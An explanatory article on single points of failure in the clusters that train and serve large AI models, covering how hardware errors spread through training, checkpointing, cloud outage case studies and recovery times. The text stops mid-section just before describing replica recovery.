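# Single points of failure in the shared computing systems that train and serve AI models, and their effect on model integrity

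## How models are trained and served on shared computing systems

A large AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights in many small steps, using a huge body of text or other data. They then serve the finished model, which means running it to answer users' requests. Both jobs are too big for one machine, so they run on clusters of thousands of processors that share a network, storage, power, cooling and the software that assigns the work. Some developers own their clusters and others rent them, and several customers or teams ("tenants") often use the same hardware.

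A single point of failure is a part whose loss or corruption alone can stop or corrupt the whole system. With most computing services, people worry chiefly about outages. With AI models, they also have to worry that training will continue but produce a different model from the one its makers specified, or that users will get answers from something other than the model its makers tested. A model has integrity if its weights and outputs are what its makers' code, data and settings should produce.

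### From chip to cloud region

The basic unit is the accelerator, a chip designed for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. Llama 3 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion weights, is old by now, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) still describes its training hardware in unusual detail. Each server has two ordinary processors (CPUs) and eight GPUs connected by a fast short-range link. Two servers and one network switch make a rack. A pod has 192 racks, or 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods in one building make a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, of which the training run used up to 16,384. Every GPU can send data at full speed within its pod, but the network between pods has only a seventh of the capacity needed for full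 speed.

Clusters have since grown too large for a single building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that spans several neighbouring data centres, where the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack. Engineers therefore keep the parts of a job that exchange the most data close together. Because the job is laid out to match the network, they can predict which part of it will be lost if a switch or a building fails.

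The servers in a cluster share services such as storage and scheduling. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers and 504 GPUs with three physically separate networks: one for traffic between GPUs, one for storage and one for management. All the servers read and write the same file store. Five organisations jointly run the cluster, including a cloud operator, a model developer and a storage company. Lablup supplies the scheduler, the program that decides which job gets which machines. A job that needs 60 servers waits in the queue until it can get all 60 at once, because with only some of them it would hang while trying to set up communication.

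The scheduler is part of the control plane, the software that starts, stops, places and configures jobs. The data plane does the work itself, such as running a server or reading from disk. *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (Amazon Web Services, 2022) describes control planes as more complicated than data planes and statistically more likely to fail.

A fault domain is a group of machines that one fault can take down together. On Jupiter, the cluster where the research institute Ai2 trained the robot-control model of *MolmoAct2* (2026), the 128 servers stand in cabinets of five. Each cabinet has its own power and cooling, so a power fault in one cabinet takes down 40 GPUs. A cloud region is a much larger fault domain. AWS builds each region from at least three "availability zones", which are data centres with independent power and networking, up to about 100 km apart. Smaller physical fault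 domains sit inside larger ones, but a fault in a shared service can affect several of them at once. Jupiter's roughly two dozen cabinets all depend on one storage cluster, so they form a single fault domain for storage faults.

### One training step

Most large runs use synchronous training, in which all chips must finish each step before the next begins. The chips are divided into groups called data-parallel replicas. Each replica holds one full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data.

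In each step, every replica takes a fresh batch of data and computes the model's predictions. It then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each weight that would reduce the prediction error. An operation called all-reduce then adds up the replicas' gradients and gives every replica the total. In the version that Salpekar and colleagues use, corresponding chips from the N replicas form a ring. Each chip passes a portion of its gradient to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and sends the result on. After N − 1 passes, every chip has the finished total for one portion, and another N − 1 passes distribute the finished portions to every chip. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, then updates the weights. Because the replicas were identical before the step and all applied the same total, they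 are identical after it. On Meta's largest cluster, a step takes about 20 seconds.

A training run periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and training state from which it can restart. Salpekar and colleagues save one every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour, while the median interval during the main phase of training on Lablup's cluster was 2.2 hours. In Meta's design, only one replica writes out the weights and the optimizer's state, since the others should hold the same numbers. This greatly reduces traffic, but any errors in that replica's weights or optimizer state are saved in the checkpoint.

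### One copy, many chips

A replica is spread across a group of chips because no single chip has enough memory to hold it. NVIDIA (2026), in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, estimates that training a model with 405 billion weights takes about 12,900 gigabytes of memory: 810 for the weights, 1,620 for gradients, 4,860 for the optimizer's state and about 5,600 for intermediate results. Each GPU in the Llama 3 run had 80 gigabytes.

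Engineers combine several methods of dividing a copy of a model among chips. Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices so that several chips work on the same multiplication. It needs constant, fast exchange between chips and usually stays inside one server. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, and the data pass from group to group. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token (a word or word fragment) to only a few of them. It places different experts on different chips.

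The main configuration of the Llama 3 training run used 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism to split each copy of the model across 128 chips. It ran 128 copies, for a total of 16,384 chips. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with 16 pipeline stages, 8-way expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism, so a full set of its weights also took 128 chips. Its developers trained it for about 73 days, first on 1,024 GPUs and later on 1,536.

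Each chip holds an essential part of its model replica, so if one chip fails, the whole replica stops working. In a fully synchronous run, all the other replicas must then wait. Meta's engineers warned that a single GPU failure during Llama 3 training might force a restart of the entire job.

### How one error reaches every copy

Dead chips at least make themselves known. Suppose instead that a chip in one of 128 replicas miscalculates and nobody notices. Write g₁ to g₁₂₈ for the correct gradients. The correct average is

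ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₂₈) / 128.

If one replica contributes g₁ + E instead of g₁, the average becomes ḡ + E/128, and every copy of the model takes a step with the same error. The copies remain identical to the last bit, so comparing them does not reveal the error. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (Meta, 2025) describes the same mechanism from Meta's experience. As long as a corrupted gradient stays within the normal range of numbers, the cluster exchanges it as if it were correct, and training appears to progress.

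Dividing by 128 gives some protection against small errors, but hardware errors can be large. An error E about as large as the gradient itself moves the average by less than one percent, and training is noisy anyway. In the common 32-bit number format, however, flipping one particular bit can multiply a value by 2¹²⁸, and dividing by 128 still leaves it 2¹²¹ times too large. If a result is NaN ("not a number", the code for an invalid calculation), the average is also NaN, because any sum that contains a NaN is itself NaN. Many optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, so a trace of E remains in the optimizer's state and influences later steps.

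The dilution also depends on the design of the run. Salpekar and colleagues chose 10 to 20 large replicas for their cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, so the same mistake enters the average there as E/10 to E/20. Averaging dilutes only errors that arise before it. To save memory, the Llama 3 and A.X K1 runs divided the optimizer's state among the replicas, so that one chip updates a given slice of the weights for all of them. If that chip miscalculates the update, every copy receives the full error. If each replica instead keeps its own full optimizer, a mistake in the update stays in one copy, and comparing the copies would expose it.

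### From finished weights to an answer

To serve a model, the operator copies the finished weights to other machines and loads them into the chips' memory, often in a shorter number format to save space. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* is a rare public account of what happens next. The company serves its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium, and spreads each model over tens of chips or more. Requests arrive directly or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. A router sends each request to a pool of servers, and pools can be configured differently, e.g., for different lengths of text. The routing is "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tend to go to the server that handled the first.

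The server computes a probability for every token that could come next. It keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one of these at random. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation.

Small numerical differences can change a model's output. Anthropic computes token probabilities in a 16-bit format, bf16, while parts of the TPU work natively in 32 bits. In bf16, 0.412 and 0.413 both round to about 0.4121, so two candidate tokens with those probabilities tie, although the second ranks higher in 32 bits. Two servers with identical weights can therefore give different answers, which is why the definition of model integrity covers outputs as well as weights.

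Errors also spread differently in serving than in training. Servers do not exchange results through an all-reduce, so a faulty chip corrupts only the answers to requests that reach it. But a damaged weight file, a wrong routing rule or a faulty compiler (the program that turns model code into chip instructions) can affect every server that uses it.

### Faults, errors and shared causes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a defective circuit. An error is the wrong internal state that a fault produces, such as an incorrect gradient. A failure occurs when the service that users receive deviates from correct service. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the wrong state or never reads it.

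Redundancy is the usual protection against a single point of failure, but it works only if the spare does not fail along with the original. A common-cause failure is one event that takes out several parts that were counted as independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has collected such events from power plants for decades. To count an event as a common-cause failure, it requires, among other things, that two or more components fail or degrade close together in time and from a single shared cause. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* says that such an event undermines the benefit of redundancy "by creating a single point of failure". AI clusters have many potential shared causes of failure because operators buy identical parts in bulk and run the same software on all of them. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of drive failures to one firmware bug that switched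 the drives to read-only, so spare drives with the same firmware would not have helped.

### Stoppages, wrong numbers and tampering

A fault or an intrusion in a shared part can lead to three outcomes, and they call for different defences.

The work may stop, which Avižienis and colleagues call a halt failure. A system that fails only by halting is fail-stop. Stoppages are frequent and expensive, but they are easy to detect, and the last checkpoint is normally still good.

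The system may also keep running but produce wrong numbers without any alert. When hardware is the cause, engineers call this silent data corruption. Each later step and checkpoint builds on the errors.

Someone may also change the work on purpose. Tampering can look like either of the other two, since an intruder can crash a job or falsify its weights. It needs separate treatment because an intruder chooses the target. A random bit flip is unlikely to hit both a checkpoint and the record that would expose the change, but a competent intruder will go for both. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity with this case in mind, as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. It ranks poisoned training data above other routes of attack, including direct tampering with the infrastructure. Text that an attacker plants on the public web, and that developers then collect in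 good faith, is mostly outside the subject of shared computing systems, but the subject does include data that someone alters after it reaches the cluster's storage.

Operators have a stronger incentive to protect availability than integrity. An outage costs revenue the same day, so, as Banerjee and Aarne argue, market incentives already protect availability, while integrity gets too little attention. Avižienis and colleagues define availability as "readiness for correct service", so by their definition a server that gives wrong answers is unavailable. In practice, though, operators measure what they can see, so a month of training on corrupted weights counts as productive time until somebody finds the corruption.

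The goals can also conflict in the design. A run that halted at every suspicious number would protect its weights but might never finish. AWS builds its services for "static stability", which means that when the control plane fails, running machines carry on with the state they already have. This is excellent for uptime, but it also preserves any bad settings already in place. The fault-tolerant training system of Salpekar and colleagues makes a similar tradeoff. When a replica fails, the others continue, and the returning replica copies its weights from a healthy one. The system counts a replica as healthy if it has reached the highest step number, so a returning replica can copy corrupted weights from one that has kept up with the rest.

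## Finding the single points of failure

A diagram of the cluster is a poor place to look for single points of failure. Such diagrams show servers, switches and cables, but rarely the service that turns names into network addresses, the login system, or the contract under which the operator rents its chips.

### Mapping the dependencies

Starting from actions works better. For a training run, these include starting a job, exchanging gradients, writing a checkpoint and loading it again. For a served model, they include accepting a request, choosing a server and loading the weights. The person drawing the map lists everything that has to work for each action to succeed, then everything those things depend on. Repairs count as actions too, since a repair may depend on the part that broke. GitLab's *Incident Review* of a Google Cloud outage lists offline documentation among its lessons, because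 staff need contact details and escalation procedures most when the usual systems are down.

Each part on the list then gets four questions. What else fails with it? Would anyone notice the fault? What replaces it? Has anyone tested the replacement under load? Typical answers for twelve parts look like this:

| Part | What else fails with it | Would anyone notice? | Replacement, and a fair test of it |
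|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The whole replica; after a design defect, every chip of that type | A dead chip, yes; one that miscalculates, often not | Spare servers; swap one into a live run |
| Power | Everything on the same feed, often including cooling | At once | Second feed, batteries, generators; cut the live feed at full load |
| Cooling | Every machine in the hall | Yes, but perhaps only as machines overheat | Second cooling loop; stop the first with the hall full |
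| Network | Every job that crosses the failed link | A cut, at once; a weak link only as slower steps | Second path; disable the first at peak traffic |
| Name service | Every program that looks up an address | Late, because machines save old addresses | Long-lived saved addresses; block lookups for hours |
| Identity service | Jobs that need fresh credentials, and the engineers' own access | At the next login or renewal | Emergency accounts that bypass it; log in with them |
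| Storage | All jobs that use it, and their checkpoints | A loss, at once; a damaged file only if somebody checks | Copy on a separate system; restart a run from it |
| Scheduler | New jobs and restarts | At the next launch | Standby scheduler; switch to it with a full queue |
| Compiler | Every model built with that version | A crash, yes; wrong instructions, often not | Earlier version; rebuild and compare outputs |
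| Software libraries | Every job that loads them | As for the compiler | Local copy of a fixed version; build without internet access |
| Cloud contract | All capacity from that supplier, in every region | Yes, usually in advance | Second supplier; move a real workload there |
| Export licence | All chips and services it covers, at every site | Yes, usually in advance | Capacity outside the licence; run a real job on it |

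A part with no replacement is easy to spot. It is harder to notice when a part and its replacement have separate names but share a cable route, a firmware version, a control program or an administrator account. Comparing the two side by side helps reveal what they share. The map should list a replacement as missing if nobody has tested it under load. Each entry also needs a date, because maintenance can remove a spare for a week without anyone updating the map.

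### The redundancy sum

Suppose each of two copies of a service is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down together for

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, i.e. 0.01%, or 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that both copies need one login service, which is down 0.1% of the time. The system works only when the login service and at least one copy work, so its downtime is

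1 − (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0011,

or about 0.11%, which comes to 9.6 hours a year. The login service accounts for over 90% of that. A third copy would save less than an hour a year, while halving the login service's downtime would save more than four.

Two other weaknesses produce nearly the same figure without adding a box to the map. First, the copies may share a defect. Reliability engineers use a "beta factor" for the fraction of a part's failures that also disable its twin. If each copy is down 1% of the time and beta is 10%, shared causes disable both copies 0.1% of the time, and independent failures that overlap add (0.9%)², or about 0.008%. Second, the switch to the spare may fail. If one copy works while the other waits, and one switch in ten fails and leaves users without service until the first copy returns, the downtime is 1% × (1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 0.109%. An operator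 who has never tested the switch has no basis for assuming that it works nine times in ten.

These are long-run averages, but actual downtime is concentrated in occasional outages. A limit of 0.1% downtime allows under nine hours a year. The AWS failure of October 2025 lasted about 14.5 hours, which would have used up about 20 months of that allowance.

### Power and cooling

On the morning of 20 October 2026, a data centre in Google Cloud's London region lost power even though it had two main utility feeds, a third connection in reserve, batteries, diesel generators and two controllers to start the generators. The incident report (Google Cloud, 2026) explains why these safeguards did not keep the machines running.

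Staff had disconnected feed B for repairs after a generator test six days earlier revealed problems. At 06:53 an underground cable fault cut feed A. The controllers should have started the generators, but their voltage sensors were on the utility's side of the open breaker, where feed B was still live, so they detected a healthy supply and sent no start signal. The standby controller also sent no signal because it ran identical logic and read the same sensors. Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controller blocked that command for the same reason. The batteries ran out within minutes.

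The site had been running on one feed, and for this fault it had only ever had one controller, but a simple count of parts would have found two of each.

Power returned to the data halls at 08:20, but Google puts the main disruption at 6 hours and 8 minutes. Engineers spent much of the remaining time recovering storage devices that had shut down abruptly, so that customers' work could safely resume. The failure also affected the region's other two zones. A surge of displaced work moved into them, and their control-plane software kept calling components in the failed zone and waiting for replies.

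When one of three equal zones fails, each survivor takes on half of its load, so each survivor's own load rises by 50%. The region can handle the failure only if no zone was using more than two-thirds of its capacity. Owners of AI chips have a reason to run them harder than that, because the chips are expensive.

Automatic failover gave mixed results. Dataflow, Google's data-processing service, directed new batch jobs away from the failed zone within about a minute and lost no data. AlloyDB, a managed database, started some failovers up to 95 minutes late because the notifications that trigger them were delayed. Among AI-related products, the outage affected Vertex AI Workbench, where developers write and run machine-learning code. The live status page, Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), also listed Speech-to-Text, a transcription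 service.

Google had lost a data hall in the Netherlands three months earlier, again with a spare out of use. A three-millisecond voltage dip tripped both utility feeds, according to Google Cloud's incident report (2026). Backup power took over on one side and failed on the other. Two rows of machines then moved to the working side, but a third tripped an overload breaker in the attempt and lost all power. The dip also knocked out a chiller controller, and the redundant cooling was unavailable because of construction work. The hall reached 44°C and the machines had to shut down. Customers of three services lost access for up to 15 hours. One dip in the utility supply had disabled both power and cooling, which had looked like separate entries on the map.

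### Software that several sites share

Physical separation gives little protection against a fault in shared software. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how three copies of a program brought down the Northern Virginia region on 19–20 October 2025. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database. A planning program periodically decides which network addresses should answer DynamoDB requests, and the three copies, called "enactors", publish the plans from different availability zones.

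One enactor fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the published one, but this was no longer true by the time it applied the plan, so it overwrote a newer one. A second enactor then ran a routine clean-up that deleted old plans, including the one now in force. The database's name no longer led to any address, and the inconsistent state prevented all three enactors from fixing the problem, so engineers had to fix it by hand. The three enactors ran in separate locations but wrote to the same record.

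Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but most of the 14.5-hour disruption came after that. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but customers could not launch new ones. AWS's management software holds a short-term lease on every physical server, and many leases had expired. When the database returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, new servers started without working network settings, so health checks failed on working equipment and automatic failover took it out of service.

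ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected outside services. AWS's summary names no AI product, but the pattern implies that a training run on healthy servers could have continued until its first hardware failure, which would have stopped it for hours unless the operator already held spare machines. The outage also prevented users in every region of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, from using one common type of login for about an hour and a half, because the software called the identity service in Northern Virginia.

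OpenAI had found a similar hidden link in December 2024, when ChatGPT, its video generator Sora and its developer API failed for about four hours. The programmer Willison quotes the company's explanation in *10 posts tagged “postmortem”*. A new monitoring service made every machine in each cluster send resource-intensive queries to the control plane, which collapsed in most of the large clusters. The data plane could largely run without it, but services used the control plane to look up one another's addresses. Saved addresses kept services running at first but expired over the next 20 minutes, so a test lasting only a few minutes could easily have missed the problem.

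The Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026 began with a software change that had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, reports the company's account that a hidden bug surfaced under heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and that at the worst point more than 80% of the servers in a key network gateway stopped responding. According to Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, the bug involved "lock contention", which happens when many parts of a program queue for exclusive use of the same data. The contention was worse on newer machines with more processing cores, but Microsoft had tested the change in its laboratories on less powerful machines with a different mix of traffic.

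*Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) notes that safeguards that should have confined the fault to one region also failed. The main disruption lasted about a day. After more than 30 hours, Microsoft was reporting broad recovery but still gave no time for a complete fix, according to *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026). Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot went down with Outlook and Teams. The effect on other companies' AI was narrower. *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had problems with the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to Microsoft 365.

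A backup system can itself cause a failure. Kerravala also describes a failure on 13 November at Workday, a supplier of personnel software, which affected more than 10,000 companies. An unintended connection between the disaster-recovery system and the live databases caused it.

Software changes may also be getting riskier because there are more of them. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who linked that month's outages to companies patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" as AI models find more of them. This is a plausible general cause, but it fits the Microsoft case poorly because the main bug there dated from July.

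### War and distance

A region's separate availability zones protect against a fire or a local power cut but not against a war. In March 2026, drones struck AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates directly and started a fire, and a nearby strike took its Bahrain region offline. AWS said the attacks damaged buildings and power delivery, and that fire suppression caused water damage (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 March. A customer who used one region to back up the other would have had both copies exposed to the same conflict.

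AWS urged customers in the Middle East to back up their data or move to other regions, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026). A 10-gigabit link can copy the weights and optimizer state of a model with 405 billion weights, about 5,700 gigabytes, in roughly 75 minutes. An AI developer would find it much harder to get thousands of available chips elsewhere at short notice, because other customers will be leaving at the same time.

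### When services fail together without a known cause

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within the same two hours. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that errors began at about 13:23 UTC for Claude, 13:30 for Grok and shortly before 15:00 for ChatGPT. Anthropic later said it had identified the cause and deployed a fix. A spokesperson called the problem an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier. OpenAI said it had applied a mitigation and was monitoring the recovery, while xAI, which makes Grok, said it was investigating.

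None of these statements points to a common cause. When journalists checked the status pages of Microsoft's cloud, AWS and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, none showed a major incident. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no fault. The failures may have been a coincidence, or the services may share a dependency that no public status page covers. Users of a failed service may also have moved to its rivals and overloaded them. That would fit the later start of ChatGPT's failure, though no company has said it happened.

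The right entry for this episode on a map of single points of failure is "unknown". A customer who kept Claude and ChatGPT as backups for each other lost both for part of the afternoon, whatever the cause, but the episode gives no reason to add a particular cloud or network company to the map as their shared point of failure.

### Suppliers and the law

The same few companies are behind many of the major disruptions in these accounts. Microsoft, AWS and Google were responsible for seven of the ten outages on Haranas's list for 2026. Because the list ranks outages by impact, it favours large suppliers and does not measure market share.

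An operator needs to work out how concentrated its own capacity is at each layer. For example, a developer might have 60% of its capacity in cloud A and 40% in cloud B, with all of B's chips and half of A's coming from one designer. No cloud holds more than 60% of the capacity, but that designer's chips make up 70% of it (half of 60, plus 40). A defect in the designer's compiler or firmware could therefore do more damage than the loss of either cloud. Adding a third cloud with the same chips would increase the designer's share further.

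Legal restrictions can also end access to chips. Export controls limit which foreign customers may receive certain technology, and companies long saw them mainly as limits on where chips could be shipped. A US rule of November 2026 extends licensing to the remote use of advanced AI chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A company that rents its chips therefore has to check whether its supplier needs a licence, and on what conditions.

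A single legal restriction can affect several physical fault domains at once. Two data centres in different countries may have separate power, networks and owners but still depend on the same licence. Losing access for legal reasons is easy to notice and often comes with warning. The risk to integrity comes afterwards, when a developer may have to restart in a hurry on unfamiliar chips with a different compiler. The developer will also need its checkpoints, so at least one recent copy should be in storage that the same legal decision cannot make inaccessible.

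### How an outage changes a model or its answers

Recovery from an outage can leave wrong data behind, even though the outage itself looks like a fail-stop failure. A half-written checkpoint is one way this can happen. In a run like Llama 3's, each of a replica's 128 chips saves its own piece of the checkpoint. Suppose power fails after 100 pieces have reached storage. If the run writes each checkpoint to a new folder, 28 pieces are missing and the restart fails with an error, which is inconvenient but harmless. If it overwrites the previous checkpoint, the folder holds 100 new pieces and 28 old ones, all with the expected names. A program that checks only whether the files exist will load a mixture of data from two training steps.

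The usual protection is to write a new folder, compute a checksum (a short code that changes if the contents change) for each piece, and write a final marker only after every piece has passed its check. The restart program then ignores any folder without the marker.

The evidence for this route is indirect. Google's engineers in London found that many storage devices had shut down uncleanly, and they held back traffic until they had verified the devices. In 2018, according to Willison, a network split between the US coasts left several seconds of database writes without correct copies at GitHub, which hosts software code, and the clean-up took most of a day. Both cases concern ordinary data, and neither company reported a damaged AI model, but the mechanism would be the same for a checkpoint.

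Failover can degrade a model's answers if the backup servers are configured differently. Anthropic traced part of a decline in Claude's answers in 2025 to server configuration, and a load-balancing change that August sent more requests to the affected machines. That change was routine, but an emergency failover moves traffic in the same way and leaves less time to check the destination servers.

Failover also tends to trigger when a system stops responding, not when it gives wrong answers. During the AWS failure, the company's support centre switched to another region as planned. The centre was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid responses instead, and the centre locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A health check that tests only whether a model server replies would also miss wrong answers.

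Shared settings can spread errors this way too. Willison's collection shows that in June 2025 Google copied a policy with blank fields to all its regions within seconds, and the software that read it crashed everywhere. Haranas reports that in February 2026 a clean-up job at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every entry, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. People noticed both errors because services stopped working. If a bad update instead changed the token threshold on a model's servers from 0.99 to 0.9, every server would keep answering but would choose from a narrower range of words than the makers had tested.

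The third route is a fallback to a weaker model. An overloaded provider could keep the service up by answering from a smaller model without telling users, and its availability figures would still look excellent. Suspicions of this are more common than proof. After users complained of declining quality in 2025, Anthropic stated that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributed the decline to infrastructure bugs. That statement covers only one company's policy, and customers cannot check it from outside. An operator mapping its own service can find out whether this happens by recording which weights and server configuration produced each answer.

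## Keeping a training run going when machines fail

Regional power cuts are rare, but in a training run on thousands of chips, at least one machine fails every day. Operators cannot prevent all of these failures, so they try to reduce the time lost to each one.

### How often large runs stop

*From Detection to Recovery* reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B in 2024, on up to 16,384 GPUs, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. That is about one interruption every three hours, or 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day.

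A later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs did better. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The run had twice as many GPUs as Llama 3's but stopped only slightly more often, about once every 2.6 hours. Its effective training time, the share of clock time in which a run makes progress that is kept, was 95–97%. If failures account for all of the remainder, each one cost between five and eight minutes. The interruptions had these causes:

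| Recorded cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the PCIe bus, which links GPUs, drives and processors | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Maintenance of servers | 42 | 6.2% |
| Faults in the operating system's kernel | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
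| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| All others | 20 | 2.9% |

Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Faulty GPU computation was the leading cause until Meta's engineers addressed specific defects and aggressively removed malfunctioning GPUs. Memory is now the leading cause. The 37 numerical cases differ because the hardware had already produced wrong numbers by the time anyone stopped the run.

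Some entries record a symptom but not its cause. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) explain that a communication timeout appears when one GPU has waited several minutes for an operation such as an all-reduce. The network may have failed, or another GPU may never have started the operation because it was still loading data. The GPU that reports the error is often healthy. Meta therefore built a tool that traces which GPU is waiting for which until it finds one that is holding up the rest. When Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into jobs of hundreds of GPUs, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

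A few machines cause a disproportionate number of failures. Lablup's operators sometimes kept servers out of large jobs because the servers had failed, slowed down or looked suspect, and three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. Kokolis and colleagues used signals such as repair tickets and earlier job failures to find 40 such "lemon nodes" in two Meta research clusters. Removing them cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a stricter policy of excluding any machine with a history of failure, even after repair. It reports 99% effective training time on thousands of GPUs.

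Failure rates also change over time. On the larger of Meta's two research clusters, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. One driver bug dominated the figures in late 2023. New health checks tended to raise the recorded rate because they revealed previously uncounted failures.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints waste time on writing, while infrequent ones mean repeating more work after a failure. Let C be the time for which training pauses to write a checkpoint, T the time between checkpoints and M the mean time between failures. Writing takes up a share C/T of the run. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The share of time lost is therefore about

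C/T + T/(2M).

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives −C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so the best interval is

T = √(2CM).

At this interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2C/M). Engineers call the result the Young–Daly formula.

If a checkpoint takes 30 seconds and failures come every 3.1 hours (186 minutes), as they did for Llama 3, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 0.5 × 186), or about 14 minutes. Writing checkpoints and repeating lost work each take 3.7% of the time, for a total of 7.3%. With a failure every 18 minutes, Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs, the best interval drops to about 4 minutes and the total loss rises to 23.6%. Failures are ten times as frequent in the second case, but the loss only triples because it grows with the square root of the failure rate.

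The checkpoint interval does not have to be exact. Doubling it from the optimum increases the time lost by only a quarter, e.g. from 7.3% to 9.2% in the first case. Small clusters lose little time even with long intervals. Lablup recorded 17 failure events in 55 days, about one every three days, so its typical interval of 2.2 hours would lose only about 1.4% of its time to repeated work.

The formula leaves out the time R that it takes to restart, because R does not affect the best interval in this simple model. It does affect the total loss. Kokolis and colleagues estimate effective training time as

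(1 − (R + T/2)/M) / (1 + C/T).

With a ten-minute restart, this gives 88% at one failure every 3.1 hours and about 29% at one every 18 minutes. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the estimate assumes that R and T/2 are much shorter than M. At one failure every 18 minutes, restarts alone take up more than half of the clock time, and better checkpoint timing cannot recover it.

*SPARe* (2026) gives a different formula for runs in which restarts dominate: T = C + √(C² + 2C(M + R)). For the 18-minute case, it gives about 6 minutes instead of 4. For the 3.1-hour case, the two formulas differ by less than a minute.

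Both results assume that failures are unrelated to checkpoints. If writing a checkpoint overloads the storage and crashes the job just before the checkpoint is complete, the run loses almost the whole interval of work instead of half. The formulas also assume that the saved state is correct, but a hidden hardware error can corrupt it.

### Why a full restart takes ten minutes

In a fully synchronous run, one failed GPU forces every machine to restart. Salpekar and colleagues timed the stages of a restart on up to 98,000 GPUs. If the job releases all its GPUs and requests a new set, allocation can take five minutes. Keeping a few machines on standby removes most of that delay. The GPUs must then reconnect, which takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software must compile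 code and load the first batches of data. Even after much optimisation, the whole process took up to ten minutes.

If a failure occurs every 18 minutes and recovery takes ten, the run can train for eight minutes out of every 18, or 44% of the time. Useful training time would be even lower, because the run has to repeat the work it lost. At Meta's interval of roughly half an hour between checkpoints, most failures would happen before the run had saved anything new.

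Restarts can also fail, for example when the new job runs into the same broken machine or setting. Lablup's system automatically retried failed jobs, usually after about 11 minutes. It made 73 attempts in 12 series, and only four series ended in a working job. Manual recovery succeeded even less often, in 12.5% of cases, and its median downtime was 3.3 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for automatic recovery. These are small numbers from one cluster, but they show why an operator should measure the time until training actually resumes.

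### Training on while one replica recovers

Salpekar and colleagues tested their system, in which the other replicas train on when one fails, on 98,304 GPUs in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. Recovery works as follows:

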